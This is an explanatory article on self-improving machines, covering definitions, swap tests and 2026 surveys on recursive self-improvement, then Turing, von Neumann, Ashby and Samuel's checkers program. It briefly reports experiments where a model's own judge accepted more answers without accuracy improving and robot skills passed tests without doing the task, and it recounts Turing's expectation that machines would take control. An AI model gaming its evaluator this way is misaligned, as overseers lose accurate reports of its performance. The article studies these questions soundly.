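# Self-improving machines since the 1940s: the proposals, and what has been shown to work

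## What counts as a self-improving machine

A self-improving machine, now nearly always a computer program, changes its own workings and performs better as a result. People have proposed such machines since 1947, and since the 1950s they have built programs that partly fit this description. Much of the interest comes from the "intelligence explosion", the mathematician I. J. Good's conjecture that machines able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. How close any real program comes to that is hard to judge without agreeing on what "self-improving" means. People have applied the term both to a chatbot that corrects its own sentence and to software that might one day design its own replacement.

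A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out. A neural network is a kind of program loosely based on how brain cells work. Almost all of its useful behaviour comes from its weights rather than from instructions that somebody wrote. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large network, that determine which output follows from which input. Training is the process of adjusting the weights until the outputs are right more often. A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. With further training, it can answer questions and write programs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the results, such as 100 programming problems with automatic checks.

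### Learning, self-modification, self-improvement, recursion

A spam filter learns, meaning that it gets better at a task by a procedure that does not itself change. Whenever a user marks a message as junk, a formula raises the weights of the words in it. The filter catches more junk after a year than after a day, but the formula is still the one the programmer wrote. The filter meets the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1997 definition, under which a program learns if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) begins from that definition.

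Self-modification means that a system changes its own program, rules or weights, whether or not the change improves it. Roman Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) includes the example of some computer viruses, which scramble their own code so that scanners do not recognise them. This makes a virus harder to detect but no better at anything it did before.

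Self-improvement is self-modification that raises measured performance. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run, and a good one also makes those instructions run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, a good one can improve itself by compiling its own code. Yampolskiy supposes that the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, with the gain falling to zero after a few more passes.

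The compiler gets stuck because it has become faster at making the same optimisations but no better at finding new ones. In recursive self-improvement, an improvement must also make the system better at finding the next one. For example, a program that tunes its own settings might rewrite its tuning procedure and from then on find better settings than the old procedure would have.

These categories overlap. The spam filter changes its own weights and catches more spam, so it also improves itself under a literal reading of the definitions. No wording seems to remove the overlap entirely, so readers can learn little about a system from its label.

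### Five questions to put to any system

Particulars do more to tell systems apart:

1. What may the system change?
2. What stays fixed?
3. Who or what judges a change?
4. Does the gain appear on held-out tasks, against a baseline that had equal effort?
5. Is the changed system better at making the next change?

What can change in a self-improving machine and what stays fixed depend on where one draws the system's boundary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive improvement need not mean one AI rewriting itself; it could involve AI agents, people, automated evaluators and computers working together. But if the boundary includes the programmers, every software company is a self-improving system. A useful description specifies which parts, such as the weights, the search procedure or the goal, can change and which stay fixed.

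Running a procedure is also different from changing it, though the two are easy to confuse. Software that adds each day's attempts to a table has new data every day but uses the same method. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a robotics paper, counts a change as self-improvement only if it alters part of the improvement mechanism itself, such as its objective, its update rule or its criterion for selecting candidates, and the system keeps the change for later rounds.

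The improver is the person or part of a system that proposes changes. The evaluator decides whether to keep a change, and can be a score, a proof, a test suite, a model or a person. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, include the evaluator in their definition because "better" means nothing without one. They sort systems by whether a person reviews every change, people audit the results of an automatic check, or no person reviews anything. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in their survey describe systems in the second group that improve against a fixed, external evaluator.

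A system with a faulty evaluator improves at the wrong thing. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers, but the share of correct answers did not change. The experimenters tracked that share separately, without giving the judge access to it. The paper also cites a robotics experiment in which revised skills kept passing their tests but the robot never completed the task.

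Testing on held-out tasks, which experimenters keep out of the improvement process, is a partial remedy. If a program tries 1,000 settings and keeps the one with the best benchmark score, some of that score is luck that won't carry over to new tasks. The baseline also matters, because a program that makes 1,000 attempts at improving itself uses a lot of computing time. The unimproved program might have done as well with the same time, say by producing many answers to each problem and submitting the best. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reviewed 90 studies whose authors describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60% reported results on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes. *Who Improves the Robot?* applied a related standard to the evaluation protocols of seven systems and found that five did not establish any improvement across tasks.

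Deployment, meaning use on real work, is separate from these five questions. A system with a fixed improver fails the last question outright but can still be very useful, and a system that does well on all five may never be used outside the laboratory.

### A test for recursion

The hardest of these things to measure is whether a changed system is better at making the next change. For example, suppose a program solves 40 of 100 tasks. A tuning procedure tries out settings for an hour and raises the score to 50. The program then rewrites the tuning procedure.

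Running the new procedure from 50 doesn't show whether it is better than the old one, because the starting point has changed along with the procedure. Suppose the score rises to 57. That gain of seven points is smaller than the earlier ten, but the 50 unsolved tasks are probably the harder ones, and the old procedure might have gained only three points from there. If the score instead rises to 65, the larger gain may be due to the starting point, since a program that already solves half the tasks may be easier to tune.

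The solution is to return to the program that solved 40. The old and new procedures each tune a fresh copy of it for an hour, and both copies are then scored on held-out tasks. If the old procedure gains 10 points and the new one gains 14, the extra 4 come from the rewrite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng call this a swap test.

A single difference of four points out of 100 is weak evidence, though, because the chance error on one score near 50 out of 100 is about 5 points, and tuning usually adds more randomness. A firmer conclusion would require more tasks and several reruns of the whole process. Only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more reruns.

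The hour of tuning also excludes the time spent rewriting the procedure. If the rewrite took 100 hours, the new procedure must be used many times before it saves time overall. Pu and colleagues therefore call for two separate accounts, one that gives the old and new procedures equal budgets and one that counts all the resources used.

A common substitute for the swap test is to run the whole process twice, once with the improver free to change and once with it frozen. If the free run ends with a higher score, letting the improver change helped over that run. But by the end each improver is working on a different program, so the comparison does not show that the later improver is better than the earlier one from the same start. Of the 26 studies in the sample that claimed a better improver, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from identical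 starting points with matched budgets.

Passing the test once also does not show that an intelligence explosion will follow. Suppose the first rewrite raises the tuning gain from 10 points to 14, the second raises it to 16, the third to 17, and every later rewrite adds half as much as the one before. The process is recursive because each new procedure beats its predecessor in a fair comparison, but the gain never exceeds 18 points. For the process to compound in Chen, Zhu and Zheng's sense, the advantage of each improver over its predecessor would have to keep growing. To show that, researchers would need to run a series of swap tests and report the total resources used.

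### A formal definition and a five-level scale

Most current work concerns agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools, so that they can act, observe the result and carry on. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey whose authors include Jürgen Schmidhuber, write an agent at time t as a pair:

Aₜ = (θₜ, Σₜ)

Here θ stands for the weights of the language model and Σ for the scaffold, meaning the prompts (standing instructions in ordinary language), memory, tools and control code around it. A step of self-improvement is then

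Aₜ₊₁ = U(A₁:ₜ, E(πₜ; Σₜ, Cₜ))

The agent's current weights and scaffold determine its behavior, πₜ, on a set of tasks, Cₜ. Running the agent on those tasks, E, produces a signal, which can be a record of successes and failures, a critique, or a proposed edit. The update rule, U, uses that signal and the agent's versions so far, A₁:ₜ, to produce the next version, and it can return to an earlier one. The update is "self-induced" because the signal comes from the agent's own running. The update must also outlast the task, so working notes that disappear when the task ends are not part of A, and a chatbot that fixes one answer does not qualify. The survey divides the field into systems that change θ and systems that change Σ.

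The equation contains no term for performance, so a lasting, self-induced change for the worse also satisfies it, although the survey is plainly about improvement. The update rule, U, has no time index, so engineers may write it once and never change it. Ren and colleagues treat the recursive case as a further one, which arises when an agent saves a routine for editing itself and that routine also improves.

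Pu and colleagues make that further step the definition of recursive self-improvement:

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In their notation, h is the way the system performs its tasks, B is the set of choices that govern how it learns, F is feedback, and U is the procedure for revising those choices. The recursion comes from U appearing on both sides. They illustrate it with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested work. The agent might change h by adding an instruction to its prompt to run the tests first. It might instead change B by revising the rule that selects its training examples. Or it might change U by replacing the procedure for revising such rules, so that it searches over several candidate rules instead of making a simple adjustment based on failure counts.

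*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, grades AI systems by autonomy on a scale from Level 1 to Level 5. Humans remain largely in charge of development at the lower levels, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* At Level 1, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI only carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. At Level 2, it chooses how to upgrade itself. At higher levels, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment. At Level 5, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI.

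The survey's definition and this scale can give different results for the same system. Suppose an agent solves mathematics problems all day, and a training recipe written by engineers then updates its weights from the solutions that passed a check. By Ren and colleagues' definition, this is a full case of self-improvement, because the signal comes from the agent itself and the change lasts. On the five-level scale, it is at the lowest level, because the agent did not choose any part of the procedure. If the agent chose its own training recipe, it would move up the scale, but its category in the survey would stay the same.

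The scale and the survey's equation may also disagree in the other direction. Live Science describes A-Evolve-Training, an AI system assigned to improve a language model with 30 billion weights. Over four rounds it tried different training techniques, used the results to adjust later experiments, and modestly raised the model's benchmark performance. That is a good deal of autonomy by the scale's standards. But if the model being trained was not the one running the experiments, the system improved something other than itself, and the equation does not obviously apply.

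Neither scheme requires a swap test. A system could persistently refine its own methods, as at Level 5, without making them any better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) has a scale that does test for improvement, grading the evidence for a claim from L0 to L3. L2 requires revisions to the improvement process that persist and govern later updates, and L3 requires the revised improver to show an advantage under controlled conditions. The scale records human involvement separately, which seems better because a system can be highly autonomous without improving. Companies use the term more loosely than any of these schemes. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others reserve the term for fully autonomous work.

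Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, sets a much stricter standard. He told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. That is a plausible condition for Good's explosion, since any part that stays fixed may eventually limit the rest. But it is too strict as a definition, because the program that went from 10-point gains to 14-point gains got better at improving itself on the same computer.

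## Turing, von Neumann and Ashby: the first proposals, 1947–1956

The English mathematician Alan Turing made the first proposal for a program that improves itself in February 1947, 16 months before any computer could have run one. In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, he described to the London Mathematical Society the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a machine he had designed at the National Physical Laboratory. His design included detailed circuits, specimen programs and a cost estimate, according to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*. But engineers had made little progress on building the ACE, and the first electronic computer to run a program from its own memory, the Manchester "Baby", did not work until June 1948.

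### Programs that rewrite their own instructions

The ACE would keep its programs, which Turing called instruction tables, in the same memory as its numbers. A program could therefore do arithmetic on its own instructions, and Turing treated this as an ordinary programming technique. One of his examples finds the reciprocal of a number a by starting from a guess u and repeatedly replacing it with u + u(1 − au). If a is 4 and the first guess is 0.2, the next two guesses are 0.24 and 0.2496, approaching the answer, 0.25. To leave the loop, the program calculates a quantity that is 0 until the error is small enough and then becomes 1. It adds this quantity to one of its own instructions, and the altered instruction takes the machine out of the loop. The program has modified itself, but it is no better at finding reciprocals afterwards.

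Turing made his proposal in reply to the objection that computers can only do what people tell them to do. He asked his audience to imagine a machine whose initial instruction tables could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After some time the instructions might have changed beyond recognition, while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might produce the results its users originally wanted, but much more efficiently. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he thought people would have to regard it as intelligent.

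The proposal has a clear measure of improvement, which is getting the same results in less time, but it doesn't define what counts as a "good reason" for a change. Far more of the possible changes to a program would ruin it than speed it up, and the lecture gives no method for finding the useful ones. Turing conceded that although letting a machine alter its own instructions provides a mechanism for learning from experience, this "does not get us very far".

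Turing also expected a shortage of memory. He hoped for real progress with a few million binary digits, especially in a limited field such as chess. By his 1948 figures, the proposed ACE would hold about 60,000 digits, and the working Manchester machine held 1,100.

Turing also predicted in the lecture that the computer would take over the jobs of the people who worked with it. He divided them into masters, who would write its instruction tables, and servants, who would feed it cards and repair it. Once a programming technique became routine, somebody could write a table that let the computer apply the technique itself. He joked that the masters might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and well-chosen gibberish.

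Turing expected less of a machine working alone. Human mathematicians have had a long training and few add much to the body of knowledge, so he thought it unfair to expect a machine to build up many instruction tables without help. It would need contact with people to adapt to their standards.

### A machine trained by pleasure and pain

Turing spent the following academic year on leave in Cambridge, working on whether a machine could learn from experience. He reported the results in "Intelligent Machinery" (1948). Sir Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory, called the report a schoolboy's essay, and Turing never published it. It contains his most detailed design for a trainable machine, the P-type machine. The P stands for pleasure and pain.

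A P-type machine is always in one of N numbered situations. In each situation it performs an action and then moves to one of two possible next situations. From situation s, the choice "0" leads to the situation whose number is the remainder when 2s is divided by N, and the choice "1" leads to the one given by the remainder when 2s + 1 is divided by N. Turing gave an example with five situations. The table below lists its possible moves, counting a remainder of 0 as situation 5.

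| Situation | Visible action | Next situation after 0 | Next situation after 1 | What makes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 3 | Training |
| 2 | B | 4 | 5 | Training |
| 3 | B | 1 | 2 | Training |
| 4 | A | 3 | 4 | A signal from the teacher |
| 5 | C | 5 | 1 | A one-digit memory |

Training can affect only situations 1, 2 and 3. Their entries start out as "uncertain". When the machine reaches an uncertain entry, it picks 0 or 1 at random, writes the choice in the table as a tentative entry, and acts on it. It makes the same choice whenever it returns to that situation. A pleasure signal makes every tentative entry permanent, while a pain signal turns every tentative entry back to uncertain. Neither signal affects entries that are already permanent.

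In Turing's sample run, the machine goes from situation 3 to situation 1 and back to 3. With both choices tentatively entered in its table, it repeats this loop, and an observer sees the actions B, A, B, A, B without end. The teacher then applies pain once, which erases both tentative entries, so the machine has to choose again. It goes from 3 to 1 as before, but then breaks the loop by going to 2 and then to 4.

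The example also shows how crude the signals are. If the machine has made nine good tentative choices and one bad one, pain erases all ten and pleasure makes all ten permanent. This is the problem of credit assignment. With the P-type machine, the teacher has to solve it by giving each signal when the tentative choices are either all good or all bad.

Turing nevertheless trained a larger P-type machine to act as a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions and enough memory. No computer was available, so this was a "paper machine", a person following written rules with pencil and paper. The machine had about 1,000 situations and a notional external memory of 2³² binary digits.

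He did this in three stages. He first applied pain continuously, so that no choice could become fixed, and watched the machine's actions for thousands of steps until he could work out which situation it was in at any moment. He then worked out which choices would turn the machine into a universal one. Finally he let it wander from situation to situation, applying pain after each wrong choice and pleasure after each right one.

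Turing called the technique "perhaps a little disappointing", because it was too unlike the way anyone teaches a child. The teacher had solved the whole problem before the last stage began, so the rewards and punishments only copied his solution into the machine. Turing started on methods closer to ordinary education but found the work too laborious to do by hand. He had also hoped to see a machine reuse old routines in new ones, such as its addition routine when it later learnt to multiply. That would have been some evidence that learning one thing made the next easier, but he could not run experiments on a large enough scale.

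### The child machine

Two years later, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing gave a practical reason for wanting machines that learn. He guessed that a program able to pass for a person in typed conversation would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate, 60 people could fill the storage in 50 years if none of their work had to be thrown away. Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it.

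Turing did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learnt, then try another and compare them. Turing likened this to evolution, with the child machine's structure as the hereditary material, changes to that structure as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the process to be faster than evolution because mutations are random, whereas an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to remedy it.

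The experimenter both improves and evaluates the child machine's design. The machine learns during its education, but a person decides how the next machine will differ. Turing's comparison with evolution is easy to misread, because every part of the process needs an intelligent judge.

Turing also argued in the 1950 paper that rewards and punishments could be only part of a machine's education. By his rough count, they can convey no more information than the number of times the teacher applies them. Teaching a program of 1,000 arbitrary binary digits would take about 1,000 signals, even if the pupil forgot nothing. He therefore proposed a separate "unemotional" channel through which the teacher could give orders in a symbolic language. The machine could then also hold rules about its own reasoning, such as a rule against using a method once another has been proved quicker. Turing thought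 the machine might produce some of these rules itself by scientific induction. This idea is closer to recursion than anything in the P-type machine, because a better rule for choosing methods could help with many later problems, including the discovery of further rules. In the only experiment he reported, which was much simpler, he taught one child machine "a few things" by a method he considered too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

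"Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk Turing gave for a BBC radio discussion programme around 1951, describes a machine that keeps a record of everything it has said and done, with indexes for looking up what it did in similar situations and how well that turned out. When past cases conflict, the machine at first follows a crude rule, such as a majority vote. Much later in its education, it would probably have investigated how to settle such conflicts and found a more sophisticated rule. It would also devise new kinds of index from features it noticed in the old ones. Both changes would alter how the machine learns, but Turing only sketched them.

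In the same talk, Turing pointed out that a teacher could arrange a machine's experiences so that they automatically produced a structure planned in advance, which he called "a gross form of cheating". He therefore wanted to entrust the machine to a schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings. His own training of the P-type machine in 1948 would not have met this condition, because he had worked out the machine's table and decided on its final form before he taught it anything.

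Towards the end, Turing argued that if such machines became possible, they would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. These reasons suggest that machines could go on accumulating knowledge for longer than any person, but they do not show that each advance would make the next one quicker. Turing did not mention machines designing their successors.

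### Von Neumann's machine that builds machines

In a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, later printed as *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann argued that a machine built by another machine need not be simpler than its parent. People might expect it to be simpler because the parent seems to need a complete plan of the offspring as well as the equipment to build it.

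He started from Turing's universal machine, which can imitate any other computing machine if it has a description of that machine. Von Neumann wanted an automaton that would read a description and build the thing described. He imagined a reservoir in which large numbers of simple parts float about, of perhaps a dozen kinds. His design has the following components:

- A is a constructor. Given an instruction I, it collects parts and builds whatever I describes.
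- B is a copier. It duplicates any instruction without having to interpret it.
- C is a controller. It makes A build the automaton that I describes, makes B copy I, inserts the copy into the new automaton and releases it.

The three together are D, and I_D is the instruction that describes D. Once D contains I_D, the constructor builds a second D, the copier duplicates I_D, and the controller puts the copy into the second D. The result is identical to the original combination of D and I_D, which von Neumann called E, so E reproduces itself.

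E does not need to contain a description of itself, a description of that description, and so on without end, because the design uses the instruction I_D in two ways. E builds a new D from I_D, and its copier duplicates I_D for the offspring. I_D needs to describe only D, because the copier can duplicate a text of any content. The order of events is not a problem either, because D exists before anyone writes its description, and adding the description does not change D.

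*The General and Logical Theory of Automata* then considers alterations to the instruction. If the instruction describes D and another device F, the automaton reproduces itself and also makes an F. An alteration in the part that describes D will usually be fatal, since the offspring will probably lack a working constructor or copier. But an alteration in the part that describes F only causes the offspring to make F′ instead of F. The offspring passes the altered instruction on to its own offspring, so changes can accumulate over many generations.

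The by-product can also be more complicated than the automaton that makes it, because the extra complexity comes from the instruction. A fixed constructor can build a very large machine if the instruction is long enough, just as a person with a dictionary and a grammar can follow a text of any length. Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complexity can probably produce only automata simpler than themselves, while those above it can reproduce themselves "or even construct higher entities". He did not estimate where this level lies.

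Ren and colleagues credit von Neumann's scheme and later work by the logician John Myhill with showing how a system can produce increasingly complex versions of itself by editing the descriptions it interprets. The scheme does make this possible, but it gives no reason to expect that complexity will increase or that a more complex automaton will be better at anything.

Von Neumann's scheme contains no criterion of "better". C inserts a copy of the instruction and releases the offspring without testing it. If F is a device for sorting parts and F′ sorts them twice as fast, the automaton reproduces exactly as before, as it would if F′ did not sort at all. The automaton also has no means of generating useful alterations, so changes to the instruction come from accidents or from outside. The only filter is that automata that cannot reproduce leave no descendants. If the parts in the reservoir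 ran short, automata that collected them faster might leave more descendants. Natural selection would then act as a kind of evaluator, but it would favour fast reproduction over any task a person might want done.

Von Neumann later replaced the floating parts with a grid of square cells, each with 29 possible states, that change according to their neighbours. He left this version unfinished at his death in 1957, and it appeared in print in 1966. Cellular grids are well suited to computers, but this design was far too large for the machines of the time. Umberto Pesavento published the first computer implementation in 1995, 47 years after the Hixon lecture, using a few more cell states than von Neumann had specified.

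### Ashby's homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948 and described it at length in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). Unlike von Neumann's automaton, it was a physical machine and had a criterion of success. Ashby belonged to cybernetics, a movement that studied control and feedback in animals and machines. Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), a philosophical history of the movement, presents him as the thinker who extended the idea of a machine to cover learning and adaptation.

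The homeostat consists of four electrical units, each with a magnet on a pivot. The position of each magnet determines the current its unit sends out. This current pushes on all four magnets, including the unit's own, with a strength and direction that depend on the connections between the units. Depending on these connections, the pushes either counteract any disturbance, so that the magnets settle near the middle of their range, or drive the magnets to the end of it.

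Ashby gave each unit a switch with 25 positions. Each position sets the unit's connections to different values, which he had chosen at random. If a magnet goes beyond a set limit, the switch in its unit moves to another position. If the magnet is still outside the limit a little later, the switch moves again. The machine has 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 combinations of positions to try, and the switches stop moving when they reach one that keeps all four magnets within their limits.

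The machine changes its switch settings whenever they fail to keep it stable, without calculating which combination would work. A stable combination lasts because nothing triggers another change. Ashby could reverse one of the connections by hand, so that a push that had steadied a magnet now drove it further out. The switches would start moving again and usually reach a combination that was stable with the reversed connection. This impressed people because the machine could correct the fault without anyone having foreseen it.

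The homeostat changes its own connections until its magnets stay within their limits. The limits, the 25 settings of each switch and the rule for moving the switches stay fixed. The machine also keeps no record of earlier successes, so it doesn't get better at searching. If one combination in 50 is stable after a typical disturbance, the machine will try about 50 combinations on average, whether the disturbance is its first or its hundredth. If Ashby restored the original connection, the machine might have to search again for a combination it had already found.

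### Why partial successes matter

Random search took a tolerable time with four units, but Ashby knew that it might take too long with many more. In *Design for a Brain* he imagined 1,000 wheels, each with an even chance of success on every one-second spin, and worked out how much keeping partial successes could shorten the time until all of them showed a success.

If all 1,000 must succeed in the same second, the chance on each attempt is (1/2)¹⁰⁰⁰, so the average wait is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds. That number has 302 digits, while the number of seconds since the Big Bang has 18.

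Now suppose a person spins one wheel until it succeeds, leaves it alone and goes on to the next. Each wheel takes two seconds on average, so all 1,000 take about 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes.

The process is faster still if all the wheels spin together and each one stops as soon as it succeeds. The number still spinning roughly halves each second, from about 500 after the first second to about one after the tenth. Because the last few wheels can take longer, the average wait for all of them to stop is about 11 seconds.

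The wheels have the same chances in every case, and only the rule for keeping successes differs. Turing had run into similarly large numbers in 1948, when he considered searching for a program by trying every possibility in order. Every program corresponds to a whole number, and he estimated that the number for a useful program would normally lie between 2^1,000 and 2^1,000,000. In his radio talk, he applied the same arithmetic to education. If ten of a machine's random two-way choices have to go a particular way, about one machine in 1,024 will make all ten correctly.

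Ashby's calculation shows that an improver can avoid such numbers only if somebody or something can tell that one wheel has succeeded while the others are still failing, and if later spins do not undo that success. Many problems do not allow this. A combination lock with 1,000 two-way switches opens only when all of them are right, and gives no sign when 999 are. Most programs fall somewhere between the wheels and the lock. A programmer can often test one routine separately, but a single wrong instruction may make the whole program useless, and two routines that work separately may fail when combined.

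The homeostat's design made it hard to keep partial successes. Every unit acted on every other, so a change in one switch could upset three magnets that had already settled. Ashby concluded that a large adaptive system would need parts that are independent for much of the time, so that one part could change without undoing earlier progress in the others. However, such a system may miss solutions that require many parts to change together.

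### An amplifier for intelligence

In "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" (1956), Ashby applied these ideas to problems that people cannot solve themselves. He treated problem-solving as selection, meaning picking one of the few good answers from a great many possible ones. Machines already amplified muscular power. A driver, for example, controls a powerful engine with very little force. Ashby thought a machine could amplify selection in a similar way, so that a small selection by a person would lead to a much larger one.

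The person states the conditions that an answer must satisfy. The machine produces possible answers at random, and its parts are coupled so that it can come to rest only when the conditions hold. In one of Ashby's examples, which concerned an economy, the conditions set upper limits on unemployment and crime and a lower limit on family income. The designer does not need to know which economic policies would meet these limits, because the machine goes through many possibilities and settles on one that does.

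The amplifier is essentially the homeostat with a more useful criterion. It can work for some problems, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. For example, a person who cannot factorise a large number can still multiply two proposed factors to check them. But the search takes longer when good answers are rarer, so for a large problem the amplifier needs a way to keep partial successes. In the economic example, nobody would try thousands of random policies on a real country, so the machine would need a model of the economy, and errors in the model would carry over to the chosen policy.

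The amplifier was also proposed as a way to solve problems in general, not as a way for the machine to improve itself. A person could try to give it the problem of designing a better amplifier, but would need a test for whether one design is better than another. That test would have to cover problems nobody had yet solved, which makes it much harder to write than three conditions for an economy.

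### Whether a machine can organise itself

Ashby went on to question whether "self-organising" was even a coherent description. His 1962 paper "Principles of the Self-Organizing System" argues that no machine organises itself in the strict sense. Suppose that s stands for the complete state of an isolated machine and that a rule f determines each state from the one before:

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ)

To reorganise itself, the machine would have to change its rule, f, into another rule, g. But f already specifies which state follows each of the machine's possible states, so no state can change the rule. If the rule does change, something outside s must have changed it.

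Ashby allowed that one can enlarge the machine to include that outside thing. Let α stand for whichever rule is in force at the moment, and let the enlarged machine have the state (s, α). Then α can change from f to g as a result of what happens in s, and the original machine appears to organise itself. But the enlarged machine has a rule of its own, F, which determines how s and α change together:

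(sₜ₊₁, αₜ₊₁) = F(sₜ, αₜ)

F never changes. In the homeostat, s would be the positions and movements of the magnets, and α the positions of the switches. Someone who could see only the magnets would think the magnets had changed their own way of interacting, when in fact a fixed mechanism moves a switch whenever a magnet strays too far.

Turing had already made much the same point in 1948, when he called it convenient but "nonsensical" to talk of a machine changing its own instructions, because the full definition of a machine covers everything it will ever do. In 1950 he explained that the rules that change during learning are less fundamental than the rules that govern the change. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, presumably because ordinary laws can change under it.

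Ashby's argument seems correct, but it does not rule out recursive self-improvement or limit how good a program can become. It also applies to a human brain that obeys the laws of physics, and people still learn to learn better. In a computer, F could be the operation of the processor. A fixed processor can run any program that fits in its memory, including one that repeatedly rewrites its own improvement procedure. The argument does establish that a complete description always includes some fixed part, and that a change in the rest must have a cause. To assess a claim of self-improvement, one can then ask whether that cause contained any information about what would be better. The homeostat's switches contained none, since all the information was in the limits on the magnets.

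Ren and colleagues classify Turing's and Ashby's work as advanced learning, not self-improvement, on the grounds that the learning algorithms stayed fixed. This is right for the P-type machine and the homeostat, the designs their inventors tried out. It is less accurate for Turing's proposals of 1947 and 1951, in which both a program's instructions and the rules by which a machine learns from its records could change. Turing never ran either proposal, and neither was specific enough for someone else to program from.

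### Self-improvement on the Dartmouth agenda

In August 1955 four American researchers, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer project at Dartmouth College. They wanted ten people to spend two months in 1956 on what their proposal called "artificial intelligence", the name the field still uses. Self-improvement is the fifth of seven aspects of the problem listed in the proposal, which also include the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, and randomness in creative thinking.

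The three-sentence entry says that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things best described as self-improvement, that some schemes for this exist and deserve further study, and that researchers could probably also study the question abstractly. It does not name the schemes, and neither the entry nor the individual research plans at the end of the proposal give a method or a way to measure success. McCarthy did, however, want to develop an artificial language in which a computer could refer to itself and to its progress on a problem, as people can in English.

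## The first programs that changed themselves, 1955–1967

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, completed a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) in 1955, the year of the Dartmouth proposal, and demonstrated it on television the following February. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) described two ways to make a machine learn. The first was to start with a randomly connected network and shape it by reward and punishment, which might one day lead to a general-purpose learner. The second was to design a system to learn only specific things, which meant reprogramming it for each new application but was possible on existing computers. Samuel chose the second. Two years after Samuel's program first ran, a medical student named Richard Friedberg tried to get a computer to write programs with almost no guidance.

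### Samuel's checkers program

No computer could follow every line of play in checkers to the end. Samuel estimated that this would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves. His program instead looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's turn as one move, and went further when a capture was pending. It then scored the positions it had reached and chose the move with the best outcome, assuming that the opponent would also play well. The score was a weighted sum:

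score = P + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

P is the program's advantage in pieces. Each x compares the two sides on one feature of the position, such as the number of squares they can move to or their control of the centre. Each w is a weight, which can be negative.

Samuel first tried the simplest kind of learning, in which the program saved positions with their scores. If a three-move search ended at a saved position whose score already came from a three-move search, the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. With about 53,000 saved positions, the program played openings very well, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least 20 times as many positions.

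Samuel therefore had the program learn the weights, which apply to positions it has never seen. But its only measure of a good position was the formula it was trying to improve. His solution relied on the fact that even a crude formula gives better results when the program looks further ahead. After each move, the program compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from the next one. He called the difference delta. If delta was positive, the earlier score had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it needed more weight; if delta was negative, they needed less.

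For each feature, the program kept a number C that recorded how well the feature had predicted the sign of delta. After each usable move it updated C as follows:

new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

Here s is +1 if the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta and −1 if it had the opposite sign. A feature that agreed 70% of the time would end up with a C of about 0.4. N rose from 16 to 256, so a single move had less influence as evidence accumulated. The program then gave the largest weights to the features with the highest C. After 42 games in one series, the leading feature had a C of 0.45 and the twelfth had 0.10, but the leading feature's weight was 16,384 times the twelfth's.

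To test these changes, the program played against itself as Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same formula for the whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's formula. If Beta won, Alpha received a black mark, and after three black marks the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, in case Alpha had reached a point where small adjustments no longer helped.

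The program could also change which features it used. Samuel had written 38, of which 16 were active at any time and the rest were in reserve. After each move, the active feature with the lowest C received a mark. When a feature had eight marks, it went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the feature at the top replaced it. Samuel wanted the program to invent features of its own but had found no satisfactory way to do it.

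Samuel did not let the program change P, for two reasons. The program adjusted its formula to make its scores agree with its later scores, and a formula that only counted the squares on the board would do this perfectly, because the number of squares never changes. P also defined the program's goal. If Samuel had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to get better at giving its pieces away.

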